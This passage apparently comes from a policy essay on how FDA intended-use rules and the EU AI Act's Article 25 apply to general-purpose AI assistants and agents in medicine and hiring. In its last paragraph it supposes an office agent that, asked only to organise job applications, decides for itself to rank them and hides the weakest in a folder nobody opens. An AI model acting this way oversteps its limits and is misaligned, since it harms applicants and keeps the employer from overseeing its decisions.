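The condition on intended purpose is therefore a kind of goal-selection guarantee, but it restricts the manufacturer's choice of goals, not the agent's. The difference hardly matters for the feeding-tube software, which can't take up a new task unless its manufacturer adds one. To get a similar guarantee for the drone, a regulator would have to approve the drone's rules for changing goals as part of its design, and require new approval if the manufacturer altered them.

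### When a doctor can add a purpose by asking

A hospital might use an assistant built on a language model that can interpret X-rays. A doctor could ask it to check the position of a feeding tube, then ask whether the X-ray also shows a pneumothorax. The manufacturer of the feeding-tube software needed new approval to add this second function, but the doctor would add it to the assistant with one question and no software update.

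The manufacturer could state a narrow purpose for the assistant and make it refuse other requests. The existing rules would then work, but the hospital would lose most of the benefit of a general assistant. The manufacturer could instead state a broad purpose, such as "helping doctors with chest X-rays". Both requests would then be within the intended use, but no set of tests could cover every request that fits the description.

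The FDA raised these problems in a discussion paper in August 2026. The paper lists uncertainty about the limits of intended use among the risks of devices that use generative AI (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA also asked whether agents need extra evaluation or oversight because they take several steps by themselves, use outside tools and give people fewer chances to review their work (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

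So far the FDA has only asked questions. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the agency took comments until 19 October and had not decided whether to adapt its existing rules or write new ones. It still had some time to decide, because no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way when MedTech Dive reported on the FDA's discussion paper in September.

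Some critics think adapting the present rules won't be enough. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA cites two studies that call generative AI too broad, adaptive and opaque for those rules. The studies propose treating an AI system more like a doctor, with examinations, supervised practice, regular re-evaluation and public reports. The FDA's paper explores a version of this in which a manufacturer would test the device against benchmarks, then confirm its performance in clinical use.

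An examination suits a general assistant better than a fixed list of functions does, because an examination can sample many kinds of request. If the assistant answers 300 randomly chosen requests without a serious error, its rate of serious errors on similar requests is probably no more than about 1%. But the result is much weaker evidence about requests the examiners didn't think to include, and users will keep coming up with those.

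Hospitals also expect a doctor to recognise when a case is outside her competence and refer the patient to someone else. An examination for an assistant could include requests it should decline, such as a request to interpret a kind of scan it handles badly. This would test which tasks the assistant takes on as well as how well it performs them. It would still provide statistical evidence rather than a guarantee, with the same limits as the tests for goal drift.

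Someone other than the manufacturer can also change the assistant. The FDA noted in an earlier summary for its advisers that generative AI devices may rely on outside models that aren't medical devices themselves and that their developers intend to change often. If a developer updated its model overnight, the assistant might handle X-rays differently the next morning.

The discussion paper suggests evaluating the finished device as the hospital will use it, not just the underlying model. Model developers could also give the FDA confidential information that device manufacturers could refer to in their applications. That would help the FDA judge the version submitted for approval. To keep the evidence relevant, the manufacturer would also have to keep using the same version of the model or repeat its tests after every update. Under a comparable rule in OpenAI's safety cases for training runs,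 a discovery that undermines the case can lead to a pause.

The AI Act makes whoever changes a system's purpose responsible for it. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties. An employer who tells an ordinary office agent to rank job applicants might therefore have to assess the agent first. This is fair in that the employer chose the new purpose, but the employer probably knows far less about the agent than its developer does.

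The rule is also hard to apply if the agent chose the purpose. Suppose the employer asked only for help organising the applications, but the agent decided to rank them and put the weakest in a folder that nobody opens. The developer didn't intend the agent to make hiring decisions and the employer didn't ask it to, so it isn't clear which of them should have carried out the assessment.
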